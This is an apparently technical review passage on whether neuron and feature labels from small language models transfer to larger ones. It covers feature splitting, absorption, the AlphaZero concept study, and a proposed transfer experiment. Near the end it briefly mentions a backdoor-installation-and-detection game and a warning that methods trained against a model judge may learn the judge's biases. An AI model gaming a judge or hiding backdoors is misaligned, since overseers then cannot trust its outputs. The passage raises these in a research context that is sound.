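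Comparing dictionaries of the same size can make two models seem more alike than they are. The two Gemma autoencoders that Bello and colleagues examined both have 16,384 features, although one model is much larger than the other. If the larger model has more concepts, its autoencoder has to merge some or leave some out.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses a more informative statistic, the shared feature ratio. An algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching between two dictionaries. A feature is "shared" if its similarity to its partner is above a threshold and an "orphan" otherwise. The ratio is the number of shared features divided by the total. For networks of different sizes, researchers would need to report the ratio separately for each, because the small network could have few orphans while the large one had many.

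The table gives the unmatched share for each study where it can be calculated. It also includes the two main feature comparisons, although their results don't allow that calculation.

| Study | What differed | Share without a match |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Random seed | 98.7% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 95.8% in GPT-2 small |
| Nandan and colleagues | Random seed | 94.3% of neurons in GPT-2 small |
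| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | The autoencoders' training data, with the same network | 43% to 75% of features |
| Bricken and colleagues | Random seed | Not reported |
| Son and colleagues | Size of the network | Not reported |

The third row comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which examines two large models that turn texts into vectors. Autoencoders trained on different data from the same model shared only 25% to 57% of their feature directions. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* notes that two autoencoders can also find noticeably different features in the same layer when they start from different random weights.

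An unmatched feature therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the other network lacks the concept. If half of a large network's features had no match in a small one, two autoencoders trained on the large network alone could leave at least as many unmatched. Researchers would need to measure that baseline before attributing the difference to network size.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that features active on more inputs were more likely to reappear in a larger dictionary for the same model. If the same is true across networks, a small network's labels will cover a large network's common concepts better than its rare ones.

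## What happens when the larger network's concepts are finer or unfamiliar?

If a large network's concepts are finer than the small one's, an interpreter will probably describe them too broadly, and the usual tests may not catch the mistake. Concepts that people have no word for are even harder to label, because no short label is correct. But a study of chess grandmasters suggests that people can sometimes learn such concepts from examples.

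### Feature splitting

Much of the evidence about finer concepts comes from sparse autoencoders. When researchers enlarge an autoencoder's dictionary, they often find several narrow features in place of a broad one, which they call feature splitting. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first appeared in 2024) gives an example from autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

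Some splits are unexpected. In a one-layer language model, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 text (data written as letters, digits and a few symbols), while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third, less obviously, responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text. An interpreter that learned the label "base64" from the smaller dictionary could correctly give it to all three features without showing how they differ.

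Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack entirely. Anthropic's researchers found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries but nothing related in the same part of the smallest one.

Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends largely on how common the concept is. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N working features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in every N tokens. By this rule, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion features, and the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working ones. It had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all.

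Using a finer dictionary of features for the large network could cause trouble for the proposal even if large and small networks had exactly the same concepts. Suppose people label 4,000 features in a small network, and researchers then use a dictionary of 12 million features for a large one. The interpreter would have to name concepts up to 3,000 times rarer than those in its training labels.

A feature can also look narrower than it is. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but its weaker ones included references to other tourist attractions and similar bridges. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of this feature's activations are on text unrelated to the bridge. Anthropic's researchers worry less about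 weak activations because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

### Feature absorption

A narrow feature can also keep a broad one from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for San Francisco and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. A passage about the bridge is also about San Francisco, but the San Francisco feature may stay inactive. This is because training penalises activity, and the penalty is smaller if the bridge feature represents both concepts. This outcome is called feature absorption, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) includes a proof that training favours it.

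The argument can be sketched with two directions, f₁ for San Francisco and f₂ for the bridge, each of length 1 and at right angles. On a passage about the bridge, the network's activation vector is h = f₁ + f₂. For any number δ between 0 and 1, the autoencoder can write this vector as

h = (1 − δ) × f₁ + 1 × (f₂ + δf₁).

The San Francisco feature has activation 1 − δ, and the bridge feature has activation 1, with a direction that now includes some of f₁. The two features' contributions sum to h for every δ, so the reconstruction is always perfect. But the total activation, which training penalises, is 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 with no absorption to 1 with full absorption. If the autoencoder keeps every direction at length 1, as many do, the total falls only to about 1.41, but training still favours full absorption.

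After absorption, "San Francisco" is an imprecise label because it fits passages about the bridge that don't activate the feature. "San Francisco, except for the bridge" would score better, but it would describe a side effect of the autoencoder's training rather than a concept in the network. Labelling neurons directly avoids this problem.

### Is there a right level of detail?

A small network's labels could cover a large network's concepts more easily if both networks drew on one fixed list of basic concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that autoencoders don't provide such a list in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They combined features from autoencoders of different sizes ("stitching") and found that the autoencoders' dictionaries of features were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Features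 from a large dictionary often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so the finer features were not basic units either. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

The second result is partly good news for labelling. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together specify New York City. If a finer feature combines familiar concepts, an interpreter may be able to name it by combining familiar words. But *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports "over-splitting", in which a simple yes-or-no feature breaks into many smaller ones with no clear meaning. A better interpreter would not help label these smaller features.

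*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* defends the idea of a fixed list. It proposes that larger dictionaries recover more of the same basic features, starting with the most common. The researchers tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Many features from the small dictionaries also appeared in all the larger ones, and large dictionaries contained both broad features and narrower versions of them.

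If that is right, labels from a small dictionary remain useful when the dictionary grows. However, the researchers did not test models that write text. Finding a broad feature again also doesn't rule out absorption, at least if features are matched by direction. In the equation above, the San Francisco feature keeps its direction f₁ even when it is inactive on passages about the bridge. Both accounts could be partly right if common features are stable and rarer ones keep splitting.

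### Do concepts get finer when the network grows?

Feature splitting happens when the dictionary grows and the network stays the same. The larger dictionary describes that network in more detail, and the finer distinctions were presumably there already. A larger network, however, may have learned distinctions that the smaller one never made.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text using the neurons of seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They limited each classifier to a set number of neurons, from 256 down to one. If a single neuron is enough to detect French text, for instance, the network probably has a neuron devoted to French.

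On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent a property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew, while detection of parts of speech and compound words changed little. But for some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that splitting could explain the last result. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. If each kind made up a third of the capitalised words, the best single neuron would have a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓ for the whole category, giving an F1 score of 0.5. This example is a conjecture, and a low score could also mean that the model represents capital letters with several polysemantic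 neurons.

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to check which neurons are active together. If the category has split, each capitalised word should activate only the neuron for its own kind. If polysemantic neurons jointly represent the category, each word should activate several of them at once.

Researchers have also seen individual neurons appear to split. In one series of language models, a small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, and a larger one had neurons for particular characters in those numbers, such as the digit 3. These models used an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, and the researchers mention only a few such cases.

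Gurnee and colleagues also deleted neurons that responded to French. In the smallest model, deleting one raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%, compared with 0.2% in the largest. The largest model may have split the recognition of French among more specialised neurons, or it may have had other ways to recognise French.

Splitting between networks therefore probably happens, but these studies don't show how often. Gurnee and colleagues warn that more specific features in larger models could make labelled datasets harder to reuse across model sizes. If Dravid and colleagues are right that a smaller share of features have their own neurons in larger networks, many of a large network's additional concepts will be in the neurons that are hardest to label.

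### How a coarse label can pass a test

Suppose a neuron in a large network responds only to code in the programming language Go. The small network had a neuron for computer code in general, so the interpreter labels the new neuron "computer code". Of the excerpts in a large text collection, 10% contain code and 1% contain Go.

The label has a recall of 1, because every excerpt that activates the neuron contains code. Its precision is only 0.1, because nine in ten excerpts with code leave the neuron inactive. If each excerpt counts as simply on or off, the correlation between the label and the neuron over all the text is

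r = (0.01 − 0.01 × 0.1) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.30.

Choi and colleagues score labels on a mixture of 20 exemplars and five random excerpts. All 20 exemplars would contain Go code, so the coarse label fits them. Of the five random excerpts, on average only 0.5 contain any code and 0.05 contain Go. The neuron is therefore active on about 20.05 of the 25 excerpts and the label fits about 20.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.94. In 59% of such test sets, none of the random excerpts contains code, so the coarse label gets a perfect score.

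The table compares it with an exact label and with a too-narrow label that fits half of the neuron's excerpts. The last column adds 20 random excerpts containing code to the test set.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Correlation, all text | Correlation, 20 exemplars and 5 random excerpts | Correlation with 20 code excerpts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Computer code" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
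| "Go code" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Go code for web servers" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The narrow label predicts the neuron much better than the broad one over all text, but the broad label scores higher on the standard mixture. The broad and exact labels' scores on that mixture also differ by only 0.06, a gap that ordinary simulator errors could hide. Training an interpreter on the labels that score highest in such a test does little to teach it to write specific labels.

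Actual results would differ from these figures because real simulation scores compare activations token by token, and activations vary in strength. A coarse label might lose points for predicting activity on the wrong tokens within an exemplar, but the basic problem would remain. Adding texts that fit the label, as in the last column, is a fairly easy remedy.

Gurnee and colleagues found a real case of the opposite mistake. One neuron distinguished scientific paper titles from other text with an F1 score above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare in ordinary text that they barely affected the score.

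### Concepts without words

Chess offers a way to study concepts that people haven't named. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

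They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that could explain why it prefers one plan to another. For each concept, they found the simplest vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the plan. Here z⁺ is an activation vector from the line of play that AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ is one from a worse line that it considered. "Simplest" means having the smallest sum of absolute values. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

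Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions involving that concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, which left about 1.7% of the original candidates.

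The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

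All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that saw unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the second test. However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

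One concept combined improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. In one position, AlphaZero's plan allowed it to trade its queen for less valuable pieces and a lasting advantage. A grandmaster called part of another plan based on this concept "not natural".

Schut and colleagues compared the concept with named chess concepts and found it was most strongly linked to "space" (controlling more of the board) and to recapturing pieces. An interpreter with an ordinary chess vocabulary might therefore label it "gaining space", which is only part of the idea.

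The study suggests that examples can teach people a concept for which they have no short label. If the same is true of neurons, publishing exemplars alongside labels would help. But the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that are harder to teach. AlphaZero also learned without any human data, whereas language models learn from human writing, so people probably have words for more of the language models' concepts. Still, the base64 example shows that even a small language model can make distinctions that people find hard to guess.

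### How the failures would show

An interpreter can fail in several ways when its training labels don't include the right concept. For example, it can apply a familiar but wrong label, as MILAN did when it labeled brass instruments "noodle dishes."

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is too broad | "Computer code" for a neuron that responds only to Go | Most new texts that fit the label don't activate the neuron |
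| The label is the nearest familiar concept | "Gaining space" for the AlphaZero concept | Many inputs that fit the label don't activate the neuron, and many that activate it don't fit the label |
| The label is a confident invention | A detailed description unrelated to the exemplars | The label predicts activations no better than another neuron's label would, and repeated attempts may give different answers |

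Repeated labels are another sign that an interpreter's labels are too broad. If it called all eleven San Francisco features "San Francisco", someone could compare the features' activations and see that they respond to different texts. This check needs no human labels, so it would work on a large network.

A label may score badly because the interpreter named the nearest familiar concept instead of the neuron's actual one, but this is hard to diagnose because polysemantic neurons produce much the same pattern. If a neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, any label that names only one of them will also score poorly. People might be able to tell the two cases apart by looking at the exemplars. If the exemplars clearly belong together but nobody can say why, the neuron more likely responds to a single concept that has no familiar name.

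### What might help

An interpreter based on a large language model has learned many more concepts than appear in a small network's labels. That should help with finer concepts, most of which probably have names or short descriptions. In partial tests of this idea, DeViL's small language model did not reduce the loss from transfer, but Llama-3.1-8B sometimes wrote better labels than the ones it was trained on. The Llama test used new features from the same network, so it doesn't show how well an interpreter would name concepts found only in a larger network.

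An interpreter may also know the right words but not use them. An interpreter that knows the programming language Go may still label a neuron for Go "computer code" if its training labels were broad and the test barely penalises broad labels. To get specific labels, the training labels must also be specific and the tests must reward specificity.

Another approach is to let the interpreter run follow-up experiments. MAIA is an agent for image networks that works this way. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses MAIA to label visual concepts, describes its main tools. MAIA can:

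- look at a neuron's exemplars and their activations;
- generate new images from a description;
- edit an existing image;
- run any of these images through the network and see how strongly, and where, the neuron responds.

MAIA writes short programs that use these tools, revises its ideas after each result, and ends with a description and a label. For the neuron that responds to grass near animals, it could directly test whether "grass" is too broad by removing the animals from an exemplar and checking whether the activation disappears.

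Anthropic's researchers did something similar by hand for a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on code that divided by zero, but not on a typo in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents a wide range of errors in code, though the first exemplar alone would have supported several narrower labels.

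Agents have had mixed results in tests with known answers. In FIND, letting GPT-4 choose extra inputs helped with factual functions but not with functions that represent concepts. An agent also has to propose the right distinction before testing it, and it is unlikely to do so for a concept as unfamiliar as AlphaZero's.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an improved successor to MAIA that can reuse results from earlier experiments and run on newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But running experiments on every neuron would take a lot of computation. *AnyBottle* allows MAIA 25 rounds per concept. At that rate, labelling every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take about 11.5 million rounds, so it may be more practical to use an agent only for neurons whose labels look doubtful.

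Researchers could also move from small to large in stages, using the labels from each network to train an interpreter for a slightly larger one. A 2023 course project indirectly supports this approach. It found that features matched better between models of similar size, so each stage should introduce fewer unfamiliar concepts than a single large jump would. But errors could build up. If 90% of the correct labels stayed correct at each stage and nobody fixed the rest, only about 66% would still be correct after four stages. The real loss might be smaller, because interpreters can still learn from training labels with some scattered errors. But if one interpreter consistently wrote broad labels, later ones would probably do the same. Having people label a few hundred neurons at each stage would help catch this.

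Finally, an interpreter could learn to give no label when it is unsure. Bauer and colleagues tested a simpler version by keeping only an activation oracle's consistent answers. This made the oracle far more accurate but left most cases unanswered. The oracle was reading a close relative of the network it had learned from, so the same rule might work less well on a much larger network. Abstaining helps most against invented labels, which may change from one attempt to the next. It is less likely to catch a label that is too broad, because an interpreter could write "computer code" every time and be right that the exemplars contain code.

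## What experiment would show whether labelling carries over from small to large?

The most direct experiment would train one interpreter on labels from a small network and another on the same number of labels from a large network, then compare them on the same neurons in the large network. If they did equally well, the small network's labels would be as useful for training as the large network's own. The design below is a proposal, though researchers have already run parts of it.

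### The central comparison

The experiment would have four steps:

1. People label 2,000 random neurons in the small network and 2,000 in the large one, working from exemplars and following the same instructions.
2. Researchers train two copies of one interpreter, one on each set of labels.
3. Both copies label the same test neurons in the large network, using the same exemplars. None of these neurons appears in the training labels.
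4. A simulator scores both sets of labels on the same texts.

The transfer gap is then

G = S(large) − S(small),

where S(large) and S(small) are the two interpreters' mean scores.

A low score is ambiguous without this comparison. Suppose the interpreter trained on the small network scores 0.15. If the other interpreter scores 0.45, transfer has failed. If it scores 0.16, the neurons are probably just hard to label.

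A small gap can also be misleading, because modern language models can label neurons without special training, and the training labels may have made little difference to either interpreter. So the experiment also needs an untrained copy of the interpreter for comparison. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, training added about 9 points out of 100 to Llama-3.1-8B's simulation score on held-out features. A transfer gap of 5 points would have cancelled more than half of that gain.

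The interpreter should work from exemplars. An interpreter that reads activation vectors would also need a map between the two networks' coordinates, and a poor map would make it look as if labelling had failed to carry over.

About 2,000 labels per network should be enough to train on. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models to label sparse autoencoder features from their directions. Without training, the 27-billion-weight model's labels agreed with existing ones for 1.6% of features. Agreement rose to 36.4% with 1,500 training labels and 52.3% with 48,000. A person working at the speed of Choi and colleagues' human expert would need about 120 hours to write 2,000 labels.

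### Which networks to use

The networks should differ in size and as little else as possible. The Pythia language models suit this because they were trained on the same data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. These four sizes would work well here, since they span a roughly hundredfold range. Researchers would train an interpreter on the smallest model's labels and measure the transfer gap at each larger size.

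The experiment would need more than two model sizes to show a trend, and the effect of size can differ between interpretability methods. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compared ways of finding which part of a prompt led to a model's answer. Methods that use gradients (measures of how small changes to the input affect the output) tended to work worse on larger models, while asking the model itself worked better.

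Gemma 3 is a newer and more capable alternative to Pythia, but its models cover a narrower range of sizes, and researchers would need to check how much training data they share. Meng and colleagues used the versions with 1, 4 and 27 billion weights. The Gemma Scope 2 collection provides autoencoders for these, each with about 262,000 features. Neurons would be better for the main test, because autoencoders with equal numbers of features can miss a larger model's extra concepts.

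Moving the interpreter to any new network, even one of the same size, may cause some of the gap. To measure this, researchers could test the interpreter on a second 70-million-weight model that started from different random weights. If the gap is 0.04 on that model and 0.10 on the largest one, only about 0.06 of the larger gap is due to size.

The simulator has to stay the same throughout. Paulo and colleagues found that larger scoring models give higher scores to the same labels, so using a bigger simulator for a bigger network would make transfer look better than it is. The interpreter's size also affects the score. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, enlarging the interpreter from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights raised its score on the same Llama network from 0.323 to 0.388.

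Two further controls are needed to interpret the scores. The first is a simulator trained with the label left blank, as Chen did, which shows how well it can predict activations from the text alone. The second is a copy of the large network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that label scores for features were similar in trained and random networks. A random network has learned no concepts, but its features may still respond to particular words, which makes them easy to label. If most of the test neurons were like this, a small transfer gap would show only that the interpreter can spot repeated words.

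### A test in the opposite direction

Meng and colleagues ran something close to the central comparison, but from large to small. They trained the 27-billion-weight model to label its own features, using 48,000 labels from Neuronpedia. They fitted an adapter that converts feature directions from a smaller Gemma model into the large model's coordinates, and had the large model label the smaller model's features. For comparison, they trained each smaller model on 24,000 labels for its own features.

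A language model judged whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. Each row in the table covers 1,000 features, and the stricter samples include only features with especially clear labels.

| Network and sample | Agreement, trained on own labels | Agreement, trained on the large network's labels | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, ordinary | 17.6% | 18.2% | −0.6 points |
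| 1 billion weights, stricter | 14.7% | 17.4% | −2.7 points |
| 4 billion weights, ordinary | 37.6% | 32.8% | 4.8 points |
| 4 billion weights, stricter | 39.4% | 32.1% | 7.3 points |

The interpreter trained on the large network did at least as well as the smallest model's own interpreter, but worse than the 4-billion-weight model's. The transferred interpreter was much larger than those it was compared with and had twice as many training labels, so changing networks probably hurts performance more than these results suggest. Meng and colleagues trained each interpreter only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

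An unfamiliar dictionary does not seem to explain the loss on the 4-billion-weight model. When the large model's interpreter labelled features from a different autoencoder for the same layer, agreement on the ordinary sample was 64.4%, compared with 52.3% for the autoencoder it was trained on. But on a special sample of 200 features, changing the dictionary lowered agreement from 80.5% to 56.5%.

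Even a clear result in this direction would not settle the question, because the proposal depends on the harder direction, where the test network may have concepts that the training labels lack.

### Neurons with and without a match

The average gap would show how much worse the interpreter trained on the small network does, but not why. To find out, researchers could search the small network for the neuron whose activations correlate best with each test neuron's on the same texts. If the interpreter does worse only on test neurons without a close match, the likely cause is that the small network lacks those concepts. If the gap is just as large for neurons with a close match, the interpreter more likely has trouble describing exemplars from a different network.

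When a neuron in the large network has no match in the small one, the small network may still represent that neuron's concept across several neurons. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier on all the activations in a layer of the small network to predict when the large network's neuron is active. If the classifier succeeds, the small network contains the information, even though labelling its neurons one at a time might miss the concept.

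### Near misses

The test texts should also include near misses, which fit a broad concept but not the finer one that activates the neuron. Otherwise, the label "computer code" can score almost as well as "Go code" on a neuron that responds only to Go.

Researchers can find many near misses without knowing the right label by looking for texts that fit one interpreter's label but not the other's. If one interpreter writes "computer code" and the other writes "Go code", a language model can produce passages of Python. Researchers can then run these through the large network to see which label is better. If the neuron stays inactive, "computer code" is too broad.

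This method fails when both interpreters make the same mistake, since their labels then agree. Researchers could add near misses, which are texts that closely resemble the exemplars but leave the neuron inactive. They would have to use the same near misses for both interpreters and report scores with and without them. A gap between the interpreters' scores that appears only with the near misses would mean that training on the small network's labels had made the interpreter describe concepts too broadly.

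### Planted concepts

Researchers could also plant a concept in the large network, so that the right label is certain, and test whether the interpreter finds it. For example, they could fine-tune the network so that one neuron responds to wooden bridges, by minimising

loss = L + λ × average of (a(x) − c(x))².

L is the network's usual training loss, a(x) is the neuron's activation on text x, and c(x) is 1 if the text mentions a wooden bridge and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to the planted concept relative to L.

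Half of the planted concepts should already appear in the small network's labels, and half should be new. If the interpreter labels the familiar concepts correctly but labels the wooden-bridge neuron "bridges", its labelling has carried over but is too general. Planting two unrelated concepts in one neuron would test whether the interpreter can describe polysemantic neurons.

Researchers have already planted information in networks, though not in single neurons. Besides the secret words, Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on biographical facts that they had added by fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers fine-tuned networks on different known words and counted how often descriptions of each network mentioned each word. Most wrong words appeared rarely, but "book" appeared in 40% of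 the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct networks fine-tuned on other words.

Finding a planted concept is weak evidence that the interpreter works if it also often mentions that concept for neurons that lack it. A fairer score is the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. If the interpreter wrote "book" for 70% of neurons that had the concept and 40% of those that didn't, its score would be 0.30.

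Like FIND's functions, planted concepts include only those that people can define. Planted neurons may also be cleaner than natural ones, so an interpreter that labels them well could still do badly on the rest of the network. Failure on planted neurons would be more informative, because an interpreter that cannot label a clean neuron with a known concept is unlikely to do better on messier ones.

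### How many neurons to test

To compare mean scores from two separate groups of neurons, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

Here d is the smallest gap worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. With d = 0.05 and s = 0.25, n is about 390.

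Published results suggest a slightly higher standard deviation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports standard errors of 0.007 to 0.008 for simulation scores on 1,550 features. Multiplying these errors by √1,550 gives a standard deviation of about 0.28 to 0.31, which raises n to between 490 and 600.

The proposed experiment needs fewer neurons because both interpreters label the same ones. What matters is how much the two scores differ on each neuron, so the formula becomes

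n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s²(1 − ρ) / d²,

where ρ is the correlation between the two interpreters' scores. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had two language models label the same features from the same examples. They measured how well the resulting simulation scores agreed, using a statistic similar to a correlation, and found 0.57 for Pythia-160M and 0.44 for Apertus-8B, a larger language model. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, about 280 neurons are enough.

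Testing whether the gap is 0.05 larger for unmatched neurons than for matched ones takes about 560 neurons of each kind. If only 1.3% of neurons have a match, as Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, researchers would have to screen about 43,000 neurons to find 560 matched ones. A program can do this screening, so the extra work would be mostly computation.

Smaller studies can miss a gap of this size. *Sparse Transformer* tested 100 neurons per network, and its accuracy scores had margins of error of about ±0.05. Under the assumptions above, a paired test with 100 neurons would detect a gap of 0.05 only about 40% of the time.

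Scores for individual neurons are much less reliable than averages. When van der Ben and colleagues chose new examples for each feature, wrote a new label and scored it again, a feature's old simulation score did not predict its new one. Their scoring used one prediction per text rather than one per token, which may have added noise. Still, researchers should repeat the labelling with several sets of exemplars before claiming that transfer failed for a particular neuron.

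The mean simulation score also depends on the choice of text. For Pythia-160M, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections, a difference almost three times the gap the experiment is meant to detect. Both interpreters therefore need the same exemplars and test texts.

Researchers should train each interpreter several times, because testing more neurons does not account for chance differences between training runs. These differences may be small. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports five training runs whose losses averaged 1.8428, with a standard deviation of 0.0012, although loss is not the same as label accuracy.

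### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both trained interpreters score well, the untrained one does not, and there is no gap | The small network's labels are as useful as the large network's own, at least for the neurons tested. |
| All three interpreters score well | The neurons are easy to label without training, so the test says little about transfer. |
| All three interpreters score poorly | The neurons are hard to label or the simulator is too weak. Transfer has not necessarily failed. |
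| There is a gap only for unmatched neurons | The large network has concepts that the small network's labels do not cover. People need to label some of the large network. |
| There is a similar gap for matched and unmatched neurons | The interpreter's skill does not carry over well. More varied training networks may help. |
| There is a gap only when the test includes near misses | Labels from the small network lead to descriptions that are too broad. |
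| There is a gap on a second small network, and it does not grow with size | Changing networks has a cost, but size does not add to it. |
| The gap widens with each step in size | Transfer will probably be worse for networks beyond the largest one tested. Shorter steps may help. |
| There is no gap on natural neurons, but the interpreter trained on the small network finds fewer planted concepts | Ordinary scores are missing errors, probably on concepts that are rare or new. |

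Several of these results could occur together. For example, the gap might widen with size only because the share of unmatched neurons grows. Researchers could check this by measuring the gap for matched neurons separately. If that gap stays at 0.02 at every size while the overall gap rises from 0.04 to 0.12, the missing concepts are causing the increase, and additional labels may help more than a more skilled interpreter.

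### When nobody can label the largest network

People can label a sample of neurons in a network of any size if they have the neurons' exemplars. The comparison fails when they can't recognise what a neuron's exemplars have in common. An interpreter trained on their labels would then be a poor standard for judging the other interpreter, and a gap of zero between the two could mean that both are equally wrong.

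Researchers could still measure how well labels predict activations, since this requires no human labels. But a correct label will get a low score if the simulator lacks the concept. The blank-label control helps show whether a label adds any information, but not whether a better simulator could have used the label.

Researchers can test labels without a simulator by intervening on the neurons. If a group of neurons is labelled "wooden bridges", they would predict, before deleting it, that the deletion will make the network worse at predicting text about wooden bridges but not text about steel ones. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez argues that explanations should be judged by whether they help experts find errors and whether the resulting changes fix those errors. The paper is a research agenda and does not yet report results.

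The correct label for a planted concept is known even in the largest network. One team could plant the concepts and another could run the interpreter without knowing what they are, which would make the test harder to prepare for. The forum post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* suggests a similar game, in which one side installs backdoors and the other tries to find them.

The post also proposes judging interpretability methods by whether they help a separate AI system predict a network's behaviour more accurately or with less computation. For example, the system could predict which of several training examples would improve the network most. Finding the right answer by trying each example takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't require judging what the neurons mean. The post warns against training a method to score well with another model acting as judge, since the method may learn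 the judge's biases instead of explaining the network.

Researchers could test how far to trust these automatic checks by comparing the two interpreters on each of the smaller networks on the ladder, using both human labels and the checks. If the checks consistently favoured the interpreter whose labels people judged more accurate, researchers would have some reason to rely on them for a network that people cannot label. The agreement still might not hold at the largest size, because unfamiliar concepts are hard for both people and simulators.
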